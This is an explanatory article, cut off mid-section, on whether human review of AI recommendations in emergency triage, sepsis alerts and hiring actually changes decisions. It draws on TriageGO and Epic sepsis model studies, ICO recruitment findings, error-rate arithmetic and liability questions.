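# Human review of AI in hospital triage and hiring: when it changes decisions, and who is liable when it fails

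## What human review is meant to do, and how to measure whether it works

Human review of AI means that a person looks at an AI recommendation about an individual and can accept or change it before it takes effect. Hospitals rely on it when software ranks how urgently patients need care, and employers rely on it when software ranks or rejects job applicants. The usual assurance in both settings is that a person makes the final decision, but this can mean anything from a nurse who examines the patient and disagrees with the software's ranking to a hiring manager who rejects a whole page of names after a glance.

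Triage is the sorting of patients on arrival at an emergency department by how urgently they need care, often on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A nurse asks the patient what is wrong and takes their pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The tool described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* suggests a level and gives an explanation within seconds, and the nurse then assigns the level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes how one such system works. The software estimates how likely the patient is to die in hospital or need intensive care, to need emergency surgery, and to need admission. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse can enter a different level but has little time to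 decide. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage in hospitals in China takes 3 to 5 minutes per patient.

When a recruiter at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, opens a vacancy, software recommends candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can work through that list or search by hand instead. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contact 23 people. Nobody looks at the rest for that vacancy, so although most would be unsuitable, any good candidates among them are missed.

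Every triaged patient meets a nurse, who can see that the patient is grey and sweating whatever the screen shows. In hiring, a reviewer may never see an applicant whom the software ranks low, even when nobody has made a mistake.

Evidence from Britain suggests that this is common. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO's *Key findings* describes one that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Some employers first ask applicants yes/no "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject anyone who gives a wrong answer. For a later stage, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose screen marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every score,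 but in practice reads the greens, perhaps some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The same document cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The employers who gave evidence to the ICO volunteered, so they are not a random sample, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants.

Up to four parties are involved in each of these decisions. The reviewer is the nurse or recruiter. The deployer is the hospital or employer that uses the tool. The system provider, or vendor, is the company that sells the finished triage or hiring tool. The model provider is the company that builds the general-purpose model on which some tools run. A hospital that builds its own tool is both deployer and system provider. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides responsibility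 in healthcare roughly along these lines, but does not separate the two kinds of provider. It makes developers responsible for the data, the choice of what to predict and the known limitations, and healthcare organisations responsible for local testing, workflow and monitoring. According to the paper, clinicians need usable information about uncertainty, authority to override the tool and enough time to check its output, all of which others must provide.

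### Relying too much, and too little

Human review is meant to do more than put a person in the process. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better jointly than either the person or the software would alone. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out an irony in all three. Organisations often buy AI systems because human judgement is imperfect, then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise them.

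Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when a nurse enters the triage level 4 suggested by the software although the patient's symptoms point to level 2. In an error of omission, a reviewer fails to act because no alert came. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided but 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them. Omission is the normal case in hiring, because an applicant left off the shortlist triggers no alert.

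Reviewers can become inattentive without being lazy. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people ignore or override correct recommendations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had to tell deceptive statements from truthful ones with the help of a model that was right about 90% of the time. They got 76% right, much worse than if they had copied the model. Advising reviewers to "be more sceptical" can therefore backfire, and few deployers collect the data needed to tell whether it will.

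### When review adds errors

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a patient needs immediate care or whether an applicant goes through to interview. Let the AI error rate e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate c is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes it and overriding a right one always spoils it. The share of errors after review is therefore e − c·e + f·(1−e), and review lowers total errors only if

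c·e > f·(1−e)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right ones, which fixes 30 errors and creates 45. Total errors rise from 100 to 115, even though the reviewer overrode 7.5% of the recommendations and was six times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one.

Being six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one isn't enough, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so c must be more than nine times f. The required ratio rises as the software improves. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times.

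The lie-detection experiment fits this pattern. The model was wrong 10% of the time and the final decisions were wrong 24% of the time, so the formula implies that participants overturned at least 16% of the model's correct judgements, and more if they caught any of its mistakes.

It also follows that an override rate alone proves nothing. Here are three reviewers who each override 75 of the same 1,000 recommendations:

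| Reviewer | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong recommendations | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| The reviewer in the example | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Overrides at random (on average) | 7.5 | 67.5 | 160 |

A hospital or employer that reports "our staff override 7.5% of recommendations" could have any of the three. An override rate near zero is a warning sign of nominal review, which exists on paper but almost never changes a wrong recommendation. The rate is not conclusive, though, because a tool that is almost never wrong should rarely be overridden.

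*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges who saw a risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They departed from it too often to be rubber-stamping it, but their rates of wrong predictions about reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's.

A high catch rate can also mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets. In the first, people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. When the advice opposed their first choice, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong, but they were also unlikely to switch if it was right. In the second, a person and the AI chose independently and another person broke ties. The tiebreakers rejected wrong AI choices only 47% of the time, but this arrangement was more accurate overall because the AI was right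 in 77% of cases and the tiebreakers tended to side with it when it was right.

The catch rate also depends on the tool, not just the reviewer. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of commercial face recognition, even untrained people significantly reduced the number of false matches. But how many they caught varied a lot between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a catch rate measured on one tool is a poor guide to the rate on another. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, and the ones that remained were harder for people to spot. This suggests that as e falls, c may fall too, which would make human review a weaker safety net for very good software.

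### When one kind of error costs more

Counting errors treats them all alike, which is plainly wrong in an emergency department. A needless upgrade takes up a bed and staff time and makes other patients wait. A missed emergency can kill. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* cites estimates that a tear in the aorta near the heart carries a mortality of 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. In a study of injured patients that *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* reports, 30% of those who met the criteria for a full trauma team but did not get one died, against 21% of those whom staff triaged correctly. (The two groups may have differed in other ways.)

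Say that a missed emergency costs 20 times as much as a needless upgrade, and go back to the reviewer who fixed 30 errors and created 45. If the 30 were missed emergencies and the 45 are needless upgrades, review saved 600 units of harm and added 45. That is an excellent trade, and it would remain worthwhile at any cost ratio above 1.5. If instead the 30 were needless upgrades and the 45 are emergencies that the reviewer talked down, review saved 30 units and added 900. The values of e, c, f and the override rate are identical in the two cases. With K for the cost ratio, the test becomes

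K × (missed emergencies fixed − missed emergencies created) > needless upgrades created − needless upgrades removed

Hospitals should measure catch and false override rates separately for upgrades and downgrades, because nurses without AI already lean towards caution. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) examined the most common American triage scale. It covered more than 5 million visits, of which 28.9% were over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. Ordinary triage therefore gets about a third of patients wrong, which is the baseline for any AI tool.

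In hiring, the two kinds of mistake harm different people. An employer who interviews a weak candidate loses an hour and knows it, but one who rejects a strong candidate usually never finds out, and the applicant bears most of the loss. An employer who considers only its own visible losses will therefore put little effort into checking rejections, as happened with the ICO's red-marked candidates.

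### Getting the numbers

Measuring e, c and f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One method is to run the tool silently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes deployments in which software makes predictions about live patients that are hidden from staff, so that researchers can compare the predictions with what happened. This gives e without any human influence on the result. Once staff see the output, logs of their edits and overrides become available, but these can be used to calculate a catch rate only after someone has worked out which recommendations were wrong.

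Planting errors in the AI's output measures c and f directly. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, mixed deliberately wrong ratings with correct ones and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors (c) and 10% of the correct outputs (f). At those rates, the inequality implies that review is worthwhile only if the software is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Experts flagged 55% of ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They may also notice an error without acting on it. In the study, they revised their own ratings about as often after a correct AI output (17%) as after a planted error (21%).

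Field data of this kind are scarce, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin report some from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model for advice. Reviewers later judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final patient record. Clinicians had apparently stopped the other 48, which would be a catch rate of about 42%. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so a harmful recommendation that reaches the patient record does not always cause measurable harm.

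Human review is much harder to measure in hiring than in triage. A patient sent to the waiting room by mistake may return to the desk in worse condition, and the record will show it, but a rejected applicant has no job performance to compare with the score. Planted test applications can partly fill this gap, provided some are placed among the low-ranked candidates. A recruiter who opens one in ten rejections and corrects 30% of the mistaken ones among them catches 3% of all mistaken rejections.

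### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to be able to reduce risk. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Causal power*: the reviewer can actually change the result. A stop button that doesn't work, or an override that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option". The triage nurse has this power. The recruiter lacks it for applicants whom a filter has already removed.
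- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. A nurse can look at the patient. A manager with a red label and ten seconds has very little to go on.
- *Self-control*: the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
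- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk in question. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties collide.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a similar list for medicine: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Listing time separately is reasonable given the 3 to 5 minutes at the triage desk. Sterz and colleagues instead treat time pressure as weakening knowledge and, in extreme cases, the power to act.

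People who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer may let a doubtful recommendation stand. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the AI flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless treatment. To override it, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and the patient will be harmed if the software turns out to be right. Review often becomes symbolic under such pressures, according to a Lancet viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026).

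The four conditions are a checklist, not a measurement of whether review works. A reviewer could meet all of them to a fair degree and still have values of c and f that fail the inequality. The conditions are most useful for explaining a bad result or predicting one before anyone has collected data. For example, no experiment is needed to predict a bad result if the reviewer cannot change the outcome.

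### What a legal claim requires

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer who lacks any of them is therefore not a fair target for blame. They warn against reading this as law, and they are right, because legal claims depend on different questions.

A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful professional or organisation would have done) and so caused the harm. A product liability claim requires proof that a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm, but often not that the maker was careless. A discrimination claim requires proof either that someone treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex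 or age, or that a neutral-looking practice disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification (called disparate impact in American law).

More than one party can be sued over the same decision. In medicine, *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that the physician may be liable as the final decision-maker who should have checked the output, the healthcare organisation for deploying an untested tool or failing to train its staff, and the developer for a flawed system. Sánchez adds that the reviewer can face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

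## Emergency nurses and hospital doctors using AI triage and sepsis alerts

A triage nurse has to enter an urgency level for every patient, so the nurse always either accepts or changes the level the software suggests. But alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, interrupt doctors and nurses who are busy with something else. They may respond hours later or not at all.

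### How TriageGO suggests a level

Much of the field evidence on AI triage concerns TriageGO, which the emergency department at Johns Hopkins developed and began using in 2016. Scott Levin, one of the developers, co-founded a company around the tool in 2017, and Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter later bought it. Beckman Coulter is therefore the system provider, and there is no separate model provider because the tool doesn't run on a general-purpose language model.

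*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* and an interview in Relias Media with Jeremiah Hinson, another of the developers, together give the steps:

1. The nurse records the patient's age, sex, means of arrival and main complaint, along with heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure. Nurses collected all of this before the tool existed. The software adds any active medical problems from the patient's electronic record.
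2. When the nurse moves to the next screen, the software estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. Surgery counts if it happens within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient.
3. Cut-offs turn these probabilities into a level from 1 to 5.
4. The screen shows the level and a short explanation in words of which facts about the patient raised or lowered the estimate most.
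5. The nurse agrees or enters a different level.

Step 2 uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The developers train a separate model on each hospital's past visits, because one hospital might admit a patient whom another would send home.

The manufacturer's white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, includes a diagram of step 3 but omits the cut-offs as proprietary. A nurse who doubts a "3" therefore can't tell from the number alone whether the patient was close to a 2. If the explanation in step 4 shows that a low temperature lowered the estimate, the nurse can check whether someone mistyped it. But the explanation covers only the data the software received, so it leaves out anything that nobody entered, such as the patient looking grey.

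In step 5, most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation, Hinson said. At these hospitals, a nurse who believes a patient rated 4 belongs in level 2 can enter only a 3. The rule limits the damage from a bad override, but it also keeps nurses from fully correcting the software's worst mistakes, which are the ones they are most likely to notice.

The developers mainly wanted to divide up level 3 of the Emergency Severity Index, the standard American triage scale. The scale separates less urgent patients by how many tests and treatments they will probably need, and many of them end up in level 3. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) applied an early version of the software to the records of 172,726 past visits, more than 65% of which nurses had put in level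 3. The software would have moved 14,326 of those level 3 patients to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% went on to need critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients. The test showed that the software could find patients whom nurses had underrated, but because it used old records, it could not show what nurses would do with the software's advice.

### What changed in three emergency departments

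Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied that question in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States in the 180 days before and after each department adopted the tool.

Before adoption, nurses gave a level of 1 or 2 to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care, and afterwards to 83.1%. The share they rated too low therefore fell from about 21% to 17%, or by a fifth. Their recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery did not change.

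The easiest way to catch more critically ill patients is to call more people urgent. The figures in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* rule that out:

| Level assigned by nurses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses put a smaller share of patients in the top two levels and still found more of those who needed critical care, so they were sorting patients more accurately, not just more cautiously. However, the mix of patients could also have changed, which is a weakness of this study design. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which reprints a news article about the study, high-acuity patients moved on to critical care more than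 two hours sooner.

Seasonal differences make it hard to tell how much of this the tool caused. The departments adopted it between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For either of those dates, the 180 days before adoption include winter and the 180 days after include summer. In the first department, the "before" period also included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Winter brings more respiratory infections, a different mix of patients and more crowding. The researchers acknowledged that seasonal trends could distort the results. Their adjustment for other differences helps, but it can't fully separate the tool's effect from the season's when both change at the same time.

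The same doubt applies to the 9.6% rise in visits. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* attributes it to capacity freed by faster care, but some of the rise may also have come from patients returning after staying away during the pandemic.

The study also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department. This matters most for the bottom row of the table, where nurses sent about 50% more patients down the low-urgency path. The study can't show whether any of them came to harm later.

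*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage or one of two standard scales, which avoids the seasonal problem. It reported that the odds of death were 61% lower with the AI than with one of the scales, the Manchester Triage System. That is a suspiciously large effect for a change in how staff sort people on arrival. Even if the effect is real, the study compared whole triage systems, so it can't show how much the nurses who reviewed the AI's output contributed.

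### What the overrides achieved

Taylor and colleagues did look at that contribution. They grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool and compared each group's performance with that of the tool alone. Nurses who usually agreed generally did better than the tool, while those who often disagreed did worse on every measure.

A nurse who accepts every recommendation performs exactly as well as the tool, so any difference in performance must come from the cases in which the nurse overrode it. If the nurse did better, those overrides fixed more errors than they created.

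If a nurse overrides 60 yes/no recommendations, such as urgent or not urgent, more than 30 of the overrides must be right for the nurse to be more accurate than the tool. If the tool is wrong one time in five, overrides chosen at random would be right only about 12 times, so a nurse who beats it must be good at spotting its errors. Human review is intended to work this way, with a few overrides concentrated on the cases the tool got wrong.

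The qualifications are fairly modest. "Generally" means that these nurses may have done no better on some measures. Real triage has five levels, so an override can replace one wrong level with another. A nurse who moved patients up when in doubt would catch more critical cases than the tool but also make more needless upgrades, so a gain on one measure would not be enough to show better triage overall.

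The weakness of the before-and-after design matters little here, because the nurses and the tool assessed the same patients in the same months. A bad winter might make triage harder for both, but it would not by itself make nurses more accurate than the tool when they disagreed with it.

It is much harder to say why the two groups of nurses differed, because nobody assigned them to agree or disagree with the tool. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the nurses who agreed more may simply have been better clinicians, who could tell when to follow the tool. The difference therefore doesn't show that agreeing with the tool makes nurses better, or that hospitals should encourage agreement.

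Nurses' agreement with the tool would be linked to their accuracy even if they never saw its output, because accurate nurses and an accurate tool both tend to find the right answer. If the tool is right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, and nurses make their mistakes independently of it, a nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases (72% in which both are right and 2% in which both are wrong). A nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree in only 62%.

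The low-agreement nurses would still have scored better by accepting every recommendation, because they would then have matched the tool. They relied on it too little, which is a reason for a hospital to look at how they triage. It doesn't justify telling all nurses to agree more, because the other group would then lose the overrides that made it better than the tool.

"Better" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers judged a triage level by whether the patient later needed intensive care or surgery, was admitted, or died. The software predicts those same outcomes, so it has an advantage over a nurse who is also considering other things. A nurse who moves someone in severe pain up the queue may be doing the right thing, yet the upgrade will count as an error if the patient goes home that evening. Triage can also affect the outcomes. Dana Sax, an emergency physician who studies triage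 errors, told Relias Media that rating patients too high may influence the doctors who see them next and lead to unnecessary admissions. Such an admission would then make the high rating look correct.

### Pressure to agree

The manufacturer funded the study, and people who helped create the tool took part in it. ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) discloses that Levin, Hinson and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties from the technology. The finding that nurses who agree with the tool perform best favors the company that sells it. However, the study also found that good nurses beat the tool working alone, and the researchers concluded that hospitals should keep human decision-making. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis, preferably reporting upgrades and downgrades separately.

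The commercial interest can also affect how hospitals treat disagreement. The white paper advises departments to share agreement rates with nursing and emergency department leaders as one of several signs of improvement. It also reports that different nurses gave the same patient the same level less than 60% of the time with the old scale, but 70% to 85% of the time with TriageGO. Some of that extra consistency may be valuable. But agreement and consistency would both reach 100% if every nurse accepted every recommendation without reading it, so high rates don't show that nurses are reviewing the recommendations.

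The tool may also make hospitals money by moving patients through faster. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin et al.) estimates that the three departments together gained $12.6 million in operating margin over 180 days, assuming most emergency department costs are fixed. If costs rise in proportion to visits, the gain is $0.9 million. Most of the extra revenue came from seeing more patients, which gives a hospital a financial reason to welcome the shift towards levels 4 and 5 and to be less tolerant of nurses who resist it.

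The white paper describes one good safeguard, which is that nurses who disagree with the tool can record why, and the manufacturer uses their reasons to improve it. Whether nurses feel free to do so depends on the department. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that used a different AI triage system. Nurses who felt able to question or override the system without blame had a more favourable view of it, as did those who found its reasons understandable. The survey covered attitudes and intentions at one point in time, so it can't show whether these nurses made better overrides. It does suggest that letting staff disagree with a tool need not put them off using it. One Shanghai nurse interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department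 nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* was willing to trust AI but did not know how it reached its judgements.

### When a nurse's judgement added nothing

A study at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York seems to contradict the finding that nurses can improve on the software. In September and October 2024, triage nurses there also gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether the hospital would admit each patient. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 574 nurses on 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model the researchers had trained on records from the same hospitals.

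Nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time. The model, which predicted admission for any patient with a probability above 50%, was right 86.7% of the time. Combining the two by a vote gave an accuracy of 86.2%, or roughly 230 more wrong predictions across the whole set than the model made alone.

Accuracy is a limited measure here because the nurses' results imply that the hospitals admitted only about 20% of these patients. Predicting that no one would be admitted would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, but would have identified none of the patients who were later admitted. Nurses identified 65% of them. The model did better on this measure too, identifying 71% with a lower cut-off, at which its overall accuracy was 85.4%.

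The model's inputs already included the triage level the nurse had assigned and the notes the nurse had typed, and the level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The study therefore tested whether a nurse's yes or no adds anything to a model that already contains much of the same nurse's judgement. TriageGO, by contrast, makes its recommendation before the nurse assigns a level.

Most importantly, this was not human review, because no nurse saw the model's prediction and decided whether to depart from it. Each nurse gave an answer for every patient, even when they had no strong opinion, and the vote counted guesses and confident answers equally. In the TriageGO study, by contrast, the nurses who beat the software changed only a few of its recommendations.

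An older study that Nover and colleagues cite supports this explanation. The nurses in that study were less accurate overall than a simple scoring tool at predicting admissions, but more accurate when they were confident. The researchers suggested using the score by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. Nover and colleagues did not ask nurses how sure they were, so their data can't show whether that rule would have worked at Mount Sinai. Their result still suggests that an extra human opinion doesn't always help. A hospital that asks nurses to second-guess a good model on every patient may get worse decisions than one that asks them to speak up only when they have a reason.

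### Sepsis alerts: the early evidence

Triage software makes its suggestion while a person who has just examined the patient is deciding what to do, whereas sepsis software runs in the background, often for days. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes, and a score above a threshold set by the hospital can trigger an alert.

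Early independent results were poor. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* both summarise an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff who relied on the alerts would have made about seven unnecessary checks for every useful one.

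Results also varied widely between hospitals. Accuracy is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations of the first Epic model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

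Epic disputed that its model overwhelmed staff. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's director of nursing said the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist of warning signs. This is a fair point, since hospitals without AI also had false alarms. But fewer alerts are an improvement only if the model still catches the patients who have sepsis, and Epic's claim that its model was also more sensitive than SIRS came from its own analysis.

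A less obvious problem was that the software could alert doctors to sepsis they already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. The first Epic model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected the disease. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and then receive an alert about it. The doctor would naturally agree with the alert, so a hospital that counted agreement as success would overestimate the software's usefulness.

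The most encouraging early evidence comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Researchers followed its use across more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 5.1 points and a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% for patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours and 18% for the others.

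If the alerts caused that difference, responding promptly would save about one life for every 30 patients with sepsis. But quick responses were not randomly assigned. Clinicians may have confirmed an alert sooner because the signs were already clear and the treatment obvious, or because the ward had enough staff that day, which helps patients with or without software. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* states that acting within three hours reduced mortality, but the study design cannot prove this.

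The comparison also leaves out patients without sepsis, so it covers the value of answering a true alert promptly but does not account for what staff gave up to answer false ones.

### The newer Epic model and the volume of alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. They evaluated both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the threshold at each health system so that the software would flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

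The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. It also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUCs fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. These are the results that matter most to the staff who receive the alerts:

| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | High scores to check per score followed by sepsis within 4 hours | Median lead over clinicians, for correct flags |
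|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 69 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 60 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 24 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 43 | 3.2 hours |

The third column looks much worse than the second because it counts individual scores, while the second counts patients. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 high scores, one every 15 minutes.

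A sepsis alert that comes several hours early could be very valuable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But early alerts are also harder to review. Seven hours before doctors would otherwise suspect sepsis, the patient may look quite well, and a nurse who goes to the bedside will find little to confirm the alert, which makes it easy to dismiss.

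Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study covered 198,494 encounters over five and a half months, and these figures work out to about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of them with sepsis.

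The number of wrong alerts depended on how sepsis was defined. Sepsis affected 5,832 of the patients under the definition that researchers use most, but only 2,366 under the one used for American hospital quality reporting. A doctor who dismissed an alert could therefore be wrong under the first definition but right under the second. Hospitals need to choose one definition before they measure how well their staff handle alerts.

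Neither study measured how fast staff responded or whether the alerts saved lives. TREWS remains the main evidence on both questions, though that evidence is uncertain. The new figures do explain why staff might respond slowly. At the four health systems, 74% to 87% of the second version's flags were false alarms. A doctor who dismissed every flag without looking would usually be right, but would also dismiss every correct early warning.

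This is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones as well. Nominal review usually means accepting the AI's output without thinking, as when a triage nurse clicks "agree" out of habit, but alert fatigue leads ward doctors to click "dismiss" without thinking, which produces a high override rate. Checking alerts can still be worthwhile when most of them are false. At Michigan, staff would make nearly seven false checks for every true one, so responding is worthwhile if an early catch does more than seven times as much good as a false check does harm. Because sepsis kills around one patient in ten, a few minutes at the bedside will often be justified, but staff already have too little time on their shifts.

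Hospitals can raise the threshold, which cuts false alerts but misses more patients. They can also limit repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues modelled a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. A patient with a constantly high score would then trigger three alerts a day instead of 96. But if a doctor wrongly dismisses the first alert and the patient gets worse an hour later, the software won't send another until the eight hours are up.

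## Trials that gave clinicians wrong AI advice

Several research teams have tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. They write up patients whose diagnosis they already know, make the AI advice wrong in some cases, and count how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

### Forty-four physicians with AI training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, a team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025). The 44 participants should have been hard to mislead because they had all completed a 20-hour course on what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

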